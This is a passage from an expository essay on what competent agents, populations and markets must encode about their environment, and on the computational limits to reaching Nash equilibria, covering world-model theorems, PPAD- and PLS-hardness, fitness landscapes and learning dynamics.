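- The agent always sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.
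- For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From the agent's behaviour alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is ½ and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.05 for one that can handle 201.

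The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times and must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. A competent robot chooses "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. If it switches when r is about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. An observer can learn this without looking inside the robot or assuming that it satisfies any axioms of rational choice.

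The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares only about the next result. Such an agent needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. A competent agent can also be ignorant of rare events. For a result with a probability of one in a thousand, the error for the 201-step agent could be about 0.003, three times the probability itself.

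Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

However, the theorem applies only to agents that match a competent planner across a whole class of goals. A robot that has done well on every goal so far might have learned only those goals. Even for a fully competent agent, the theorem shows only that its behaviour encodes a model, not that it plans with one. A table listing the right move for every goal would also encode the door's probability of opening. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that people can see even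 a policy as implicitly containing one.

The 2025 proof also did not cover agents that can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to them. The two theorems by Richens and his colleagues also differ in how much an agent must know. An agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse, as long as nobody interferes with either.

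### Where would a population keep its model?

We can sometimes recover the same kind of model from a whole population. If a biologist finds that 60% of the desert plant's seeds sprout each year, with no sign of whether the year will be wet, and assumes that selection has settled on the best fraction, she can calculate that 60% of years are wet. The lineage's genes encode the probability, but she has to observe many seeds to learn it, because a single seed either sprouts or doesn't. If all the seeds sprout, she can conclude only that at least 82% of years are wet.

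A population can also make better use of a sign than any of its members could. Suppose the soil's sign is always right for the plants that die unless they match the year, but each seed has an independent 10% chance of misreading it. Then 90% of the seeds match every year, so the lineage grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. That is 1.8 times the factor with no sign, compared with 1.44 times when the sign itself was wrong in 10% of years. Each seed gets the right information 90% of the time in both cases, but the lineage grows faster here because the seeds' mistakes don't all happen in the same year.

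This doesn't violate the limit, because a perfect sign carries 1 bit and could at most double the growth rate. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) makes the general point that the limit depends on how much information the sign carries about the environment, not on how well one individual senses the sign. Anyone calculating the limit therefore has to decide first whether the agent is the seed or the lineage.

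In a betting market, the prices serve as the model. As we saw with the Kelly bettors, a price can come to match the frequency of an event even if no trader changes her mind. Someone could use a market to answer the question about the sticky door by selling tickets that pay £1 if the door opens more than r times in 100 pushes. The market's estimate would be the value of r at which a ticket costs 50p.

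But the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee that this estimate is accurate, because it concerns agents that can pursue any goal they are given, and we can't give arbitrary goals to a market or a population of plants. We have to find out separately whether the market's prices or the plants' genes have had time to adjust to the facts.

### No free lunch

All of these results assume that the past is some guide to the future. In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved several "no free lunch" theorems about what happens without this assumption. For example, suppose a program is told whether it rained on each of three days and has to predict the fourth. Each three-day record could be followed by rain or no rain, and a rule predicts only one of the two, so every rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16 possible four-day sequences. This is true of both "tomorrow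 will be like today" and "tomorrow will be the opposite of today".

The theorem for search methods is similar. Suppose several methods each test possible designs for a cactus one at a time, never testing the same design twice. Averaged over every possible way of assigning fitness to the designs, all the methods find equally good designs after the same number of tests. A method that always tries small changes to the best design so far does no better on average than one that picks designs at random, or one that tries small changes to the worst design so far.

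These theorems apply to programs, people and natural selection, but they imply little about any world we are likely to meet. Giving every weather sequence equal weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each day's weather, and no rule can predict a fair coin better than chance. Patterns are very rare among all possible sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand long sequences have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences.

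Real weather has patterns. If 70% of days are like the day before, the rule "tomorrow will be like today" is right 70% of the time and the opposite rule only 30%. The fitness of real cacti has patterns too, since a plant with one more spine than its parent usually has about the same fitness. Small changes to a successful design are therefore more likely to work than a design picked at random, which is why natural selection can find good designs without testing them all.

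## Limits set by computation and by the path to equilibrium

A process can have all the information it needs and still run out of time. For example, the rules of chess contain everything a perfect player needs to know, but no computer can work through every possible game. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) applies the same idea to finding an equilibrium in economics: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." Computer scientists usually credit this remark to Kamal Jain.

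John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. But his proof gives no quick way to find one.

### The end of the line

Imagine a hotel with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) numbered rooms. Some rooms have a one-way door into another room, but no room has more than one entrance or more than one exit. Given a room's number, one short program computes where its exit leads, and another computes which room leads into it. Room 0 has an exit but no entrance. The task is to find another room that has only an entrance or only an exit.

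Someone who starts in room 0 and keeps walking can never revisit a room, because that room would then have one entrance too many. The hotel is finite, so she must eventually reach a room with no exit. But she may have to walk through most of the hotel first, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rooms per second.

This is the end-of-the-line problem, and PPAD is the class of search problems that a computer can quickly translate into it. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for them all. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

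Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three players, whose exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities. Within months, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete for two-player games, which researchers had expected to be easier.

The proof works because a game's equilibrium can encode arithmetic. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) describes a game that multiplies two probabilities. Ann, Ben, Carl and Dee each choose 0 or 1. If Carl chooses 0, he gets £1 when Ann and Ben both choose 1. If he chooses 1, he gets £1 when Dee chooses 1. Dee gets £1 if her choice differs from Carl's. At equilibrium, the probability that Dee chooses 1 therefore equals the probability that Ann chooses 1 times the probability that Ben does.

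Suppose Ann chooses 1 half the time and Ben 40% of the time, so that in 20% of rounds both choose 1. If Dee chose 1 more often than that, Carl would always choose 1, and Dee would do better to choose 0 every time. If she chose 1 less often, Carl would always choose 0, and she would do better to choose 1 every time. In equilibrium she must therefore choose 1 20% of the time, which is 0.5 × 0.4. Daskalakis and colleagues join many small games like this into a larger one whose equilibria encode the answer to an end-of-the-line problem.

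Equilibria of small games are still easy to find. Someone can guess which options each player uses, solve linear equations for the probabilities, and guess again if that fails. With two players, there are about a million possible guesses if each has ten options, and about 10³⁰ if each has fifty.

Market prices can be just as hard to find. In 2009 Chen and three colleagues proved that finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-complete even when the value of each good to a trader doesn't depend on what other goods she has. A year later, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that for any procedure that adjusts prices based on past prices and shortages, there are markets in which the number of adjustments needed to make all shortages small grows faster than any fixed power of the number of goods. But in 2004 Jain had found a fast method for markets in which each extra unit of a good is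 worth as much to a trader as the last.

### From hard problems to slow processes

The remark about laptops relies on a short argument:

- Premise 1: no fast method finds an equilibrium in every game.
- Premise 2: a computer can quickly simulate each step of the process.
- Conclusion: in some games, the process doesn't reach an equilibrium in any reasonable number of steps.

If the process reached an equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating it would be a fast way to find one, and Premise 1 would be false. Roughgarden applies the argument to groups of people. He sees no evidence that people are better than computers at finding equilibria, and no reason to doubt that a computer could in principle simulate a person's choice of strategy.

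Premise 2 is much easier to defend for mindless processes. The replicator rule, for instance, only multiplies and divides. Someone who thinks human insight is beyond any computer could reject the argument for human traders but would still have to accept it for a population of yeast.

Natural selection has the advantage over a laptop of testing many organisms at once. However, a billion organisms can make only about a billion times as many tests as one, and thirty extra yes-or-no choices multiply the number of combinations by about a billion.

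### When is an equilibrium easy to find?

The conclusion covers a whole class of games, so a process could still match a rational player in the one game it faces. The games in the proof are also elaborate constructions, and real games may be easier. For example, the standard method of linear programming quickly finds an equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The Hawk–Dove game has only two options and is simple enough to solve by hand.

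Roughgarden thinks this is a legitimate objection, but wants people who make it to state what structure real games have and prove that this structure helps. Sometimes it helps less than we might expect. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads, and each road's travel time is 10 minutes for each car on it for road A and 15 minutes for each car on it for road B. If all three take road A, each needs 30 minutes. A driver who moves to road B needs only 15, and after that nobody can gain by switching.

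Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that selfish switching always ends in an equilibrium in games like this, because every switch lowers a particular sum of delays. This sum includes, for each road, the delay there would be with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the actual number. In the example, it falls from 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 to 10 + 20 + 15 = 45, and the drop equals the 15 minutes that the driver saved.

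The total can't fall forever, but with many drivers and roads, the number of switches can grow exponentially. Finding an equilibrium of this kind is complete for PLS, another class of problems. A computer can solve any PLS problem by making small improvements until none is left, but this may take far too long.

An approximate equilibrium may be good enough, and drivers can reach one quickly under some conditions. They do so if they all have the same routes to choose from, they switch only when they would save at least 5% of their journey time, and one extra car never changes a road's delay too abruptly. If different drivers have different routes to choose from, even an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially long to reach.

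For any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, fast methods can find strategies from which neither player could gain more than about a third by switching. Aviad Rubinstein gave evidence in 2016 that fast methods can't make this possible gain as small as we like, though his proof needs a stronger assumption than Premise 1. For cacti, a small possible gain may not matter, because chance has more effect than tiny differences in fitness, especially in a small population.

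A process may also start at equilibrium. If half the animals in a population are already Hawks, the replicator rule keeps the share at half without any search. Similarly, the drivers in an old town may have settled into their routes when it had only a few roads, and needed only a few switches each time someone built another. This is a good reason to expect some equilibria in practice, but it doesn't make them easy to find, because anyone who deliberately starts a process at equilibrium has to find the equilibrium first.

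### Peaks that evolution may not reach

Natural selection can face a hard search even when no organism's fitness depends on what the others do. Suppose a genotype has n positions, each holding one of two versions of a gene. Biologists picture the possible genotypes as a landscape in which neighbours differ at one position and height represents fitness. A peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve, though it may not be the best genotype overall.

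The search is difficult because genes interact. A thicker stem might help a cactus with deep roots, for example, but harm one with shallow roots. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) studies a standard model of n genes in which each gene's effect on fitness depends on K others. If K is 0, each gene has a best version regardless of the others, so a lineage that accumulates only helpful mutations reaches the peak in at most n steps.

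If K is 2 or more, finding a peak is PLS-complete. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain genotypes to a peak is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev proves this without assuming that PLS problems are hard. If they are hard, no evolutionary process that a computer can simulate quickly would always reach a peak in a feasible time, even with sex, larger mutations or random drift.

A landscape can be slow to climb even if it has only one peak and every genotype, with n positions, has an uphill path to that peak of fewer than n steps. A lineage that takes a random helpful mutation each time may keep missing the short path. On some such landscapes, the average number of steps grows roughly like e raised to the cube root of n. Ignoring constants, this is about 22,000 steps for a thousand positions and more than 10⁴³ for a million.

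Kaznatcheev developed these results in a 2019 paper, *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution*, which divides landscapes into easy and hard ones. In the same year, he, David Cohen and Peter Jeavons identified some of the easy ones. Suppose genes interact only in pairs, and we draw a line between each pair that interacts. If each gene has two versions and the lines branch like a tree, with no loops, the length of an uphill path grows at most with the square of the number of genes. But with three versions of each gene, even a chain of interactions can produce exponentially long paths.

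It is still unclear which kind of landscape is common in nature. Cells that make antibodies usually stop improving after six to eight changes to their DNA, as if they had quickly reached a peak. But Kaznatcheev points out that researchers hadn't checked whether further mutations would help. The remaining gains may have been too small to spread before the infection ended.

In 2023 Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and colleagues published a much larger fitness landscape than any Kaznatcheev had in 2013. They measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* in the presence of an antibiotic. The landscape had 514 peaks, yet many uphill paths led to the highest ones, which is evidence that a rugged landscape can be easy to climb. However, the variants differed at only nine letters of DNA, too few to show how path length grows as more positions vary.

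Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* offers some evidence on the other side. In 2013 he and two colleagues reported that the bacteria were still getting fitter after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, and that a curve with no upper limit fitted the gains better than one that levelled off. Kaznatcheev expects this on a hard landscape, but an easy landscape with very many small improvements could look the same for a long time.

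A biologist who assumes that a cactus has the best number of spines also assumes that its lineage has had time to evolve that number. The second assumption is reasonable for a single trait in which small changes have small effects, but less reasonable for a particular combination of hundreds of interacting genes.

### Circling the equilibrium

Even with unlimited time, a process may never reach equilibrium, as the rock–paper–scissors population described earlier shows. Suppose half of it plays rock, 30% plays paper and 20% plays scissors. A win adds 1 to an animal's payoff, and a loss subtracts 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, a third of the population plays each move.

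If r, p and s are the three shares, rock's average payoff is s − p, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The population's average payoff is always zero, since every win is someone else's loss. Under the continuous version of the replicator rule, the growth rates are therefore

rock: s − p

paper: r − s

scissors: p − r

These add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. It starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, but at the equilibrium it would be 1/27, or about 0.037, so the population circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

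If the generations are separate, the product shrinks with each generation. The population then spirals outwards, and each type in turn comes closer to dying out.

In the continuous version, each type's share still averages one third over a long period. A biologist who averaged many years of records would get the equilibrium shares, although the population was never at equilibrium.

### Players who can't see each other's payoffs

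In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied whether rules they called uncoupled could reach equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, each player's adjustments may depend on her own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Natural selection usually works this way when two species affect each other, since each species changes according to its own fitness.

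In a penalty kick, for example, the striker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. In equilibrium, each chooses left just often enough to make the other indifferent between the two. The striker can tell from her own payoffs whether the goalkeeper's frequency is right. But the right frequency for her depends on his payoffs, which she can't see. She therefore can't tell whether her own frequency is right, since any frequency would be right against a goalkeeper with some set of payoffs.

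If a player's rule keeps her still at equilibrium whatever her opponent's payoffs are, it must also keep her still whenever he plays each move with the right frequency, even if she doesn't. So each player can react only to the other's errors. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule (one that doesn't use the opponent's payoffs) can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game without memory or randomness. The obstacle is missing information, so making the players more rational wouldn't remove it.

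### A game with a loop of equilibria

Milionis and colleagues removed the restriction on information by allowing rules to use every player's payoffs, but still required the rules to be continuous and have no memory or randomness. They proved that for one game with two players and three options each, no such rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria.

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the set of all possible pairs of strategies is a solid shape without holes. If every point moved smoothly to the loop and the loop attracted everything near it, the whole solid would shrink onto the loop without tearing. This is impossible, just as a rubber disc can't shrink onto its rim unless it tears.

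But "converges" has a strict meaning here. Suppose a rule picks one equilibrium on the loop and moves every point straight towards it, with the speed falling to zero at every equilibrium so that all of them are resting places. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that rules of this kind do lead from every starting point to an equilibrium.

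Milionis and colleagues also require that tiny errors can't keep the system cycling through points that aren't equilibria. The straight-line rule fails this test. A series of tiny nudges could push the system around the loop from the chosen equilibrium to another one, and then off the loop. The system would then return to the chosen equilibrium through points that aren't equilibria, and the cycle could repeat. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some players must always miss equilibrium.

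The game is also degenerate, meaning that some mix of k options leaves the opponent with more than k equally good replies. This happens only when payoffs coincide exactly, so a game with randomly chosen payoffs is almost never degenerate. But for approximate equilibria, the problem also occurs in nondegenerate games. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues found numerically that the approximate equilibria still surround a hole when players may be up to 0.09 short of their best payoff. The hole closes between 0.09 and 0.12.

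For a smaller error, such as 0.03, they proved that the hole remains after small changes to all eighteen payoffs in the game. Games with this problem therefore have "positive measure", meaning that a game with randomly chosen payoffs has some chance of being one of them.

### Rules that converge but are hard to follow

For games that aren't degenerate, some rules do converge, even in the strict sense. The simplest is again to pick one equilibrium and go straight to it, but this requires knowing where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. If it could also quickly calculate the direction in which the rule moves from a single point, it could follow that line to the equilibrium, and every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly.

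Their second family of rules divides the possible strategies into regions with one equilibrium each. Every point moves towards the equilibrium in its own region, and the paths bend near the boundaries so that the direction never changes suddenly. The paths nearly always point straight at an equilibrium only if the game has just one, so anyone who could quickly calculate the directions could tell whether a game has more than one. A fast method for telling this could be used, with the help of random choices, to quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. Computer scientists think this is even less likely than a fast method for PPAD.

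Biggar and colleagues also consider rules that come with a score, like the total that falls each time a driver switches roads. If a computer could quickly calculate both the rule's next step and a score that improved at every step until the players reached equilibrium, finding an equilibrium would be a PLS problem. Every other problem in PPAD would then be in PLS too, which most researchers doubt. So if a simple process did reach equilibrium in every game, we probably couldn't explain this with an easily calculated score that improves at every step, and we would need such a score to describe the process as pursuing a goal.

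One conjecture is that no rule with easily computed steps can reach equilibrium in every game unless every problem in PPAD is easy to solve. This doesn't follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because such a rule might take exponentially many steps to get there. In early 2026 the conjecture was still open, and Biggar and colleagues gave a reason to expect it to stay open for some time.

Suppose Alice claims to have a rule that converges, and Bob tries to locate an equilibrium by asking her for the rule's next step at points he chooses. Alice can answer with tiny steps that Bob could have calculated himself from a standard rule. If PPAD is hard, there are games in which she can then construct a rule that fits all her answers and converges, while Bob still doesn't know where any equilibrium is. A proof of the conjecture will therefore probably need more than such questions.

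### Random search

These theorems do not apply to rules that use randomness. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell described an uncoupled rule for games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If everyone has made the same choices twice in a row, and yours was the best reply to the others, you repeat it. Otherwise you choose at random. Eventually the players choose the same equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then they stay there. Hart and Mas-Colell also showed that other random rules can reach approximate equilibria in games where players have to randomise.

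Such a search can be very slow. Twenty players with two options each have about a million combinations of choices, and every extra player doubles the number. Roughgarden cites a proof by Hart and Yishay Mansour that any uncoupled rule can take time that grows exponentially with the number of players. Mutation and chance might therefore carry a population to an equilibrium that selection alone would circle without reaching, but the population may not arrive in time.

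### Correlated equilibrium

Another response is to use a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. Suppose two animals compete for a territory in the Hawk–Dove game, and one arrived first. If owners always play Hawk and intruders always play Dove, neither can gain by changing. The owner gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by playing Dove, and the intruder gets 0 instead of the −1 it would get by fighting. An animal that is the owner half the time averages 1, compared with ½ in a population that is half Hawks.

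This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player sees a signal and does best by following it if the others follow theirs. The signals may be related, as they are here, where one animal is the owner exactly when the other is the intruder. In a Nash equilibrium without signals, players have to randomise independently. Without this requirement, all the conditions are linear, so a computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly.

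Selection can also reach this equilibrium. If owners and intruders can evolve different habits, a small excess of Hawks among the owners favours Doves among the intruders. This in turn favours more Hawks among the owners. An initial excess of Hawks among the intruders could lead to the opposite convention.

When players use learning algorithms with low regret, the record of their joint choices comes close to a "coarse" correlated equilibrium in any game. This is weaker than a full correlated equilibrium because a player has to decide whether to follow her signal before she sees it, and can only replace it with a single fixed option. For a full correlated equilibrium, the learners must also have nothing to gain by replacing one option with another wherever they used it, such as playing Dove every time they played Hawk. Roughgarden notes that uncoupled rules can also learn a full correlated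 equilibrium quickly.

These guarantees apply to the record as a whole. Milionis and colleagues note that learners whose averages settle down may still behave chaotically from day to day. We can therefore rely on the average to estimate the number of fights in a year, but not to predict what the animals will do tomorrow.

Biggar and colleagues would therefore replace the Nash equilibrium with the long-run behaviour of the replicator rule, including any cycles. They conjecture that a computer can quickly calculate this behaviour for every game, so both a computer and a mindless process could reach the predicted outcome. For rock–paper–scissors, they would predict that the population keeps cycling rather than settles at the equilibrium, which it never reaches.
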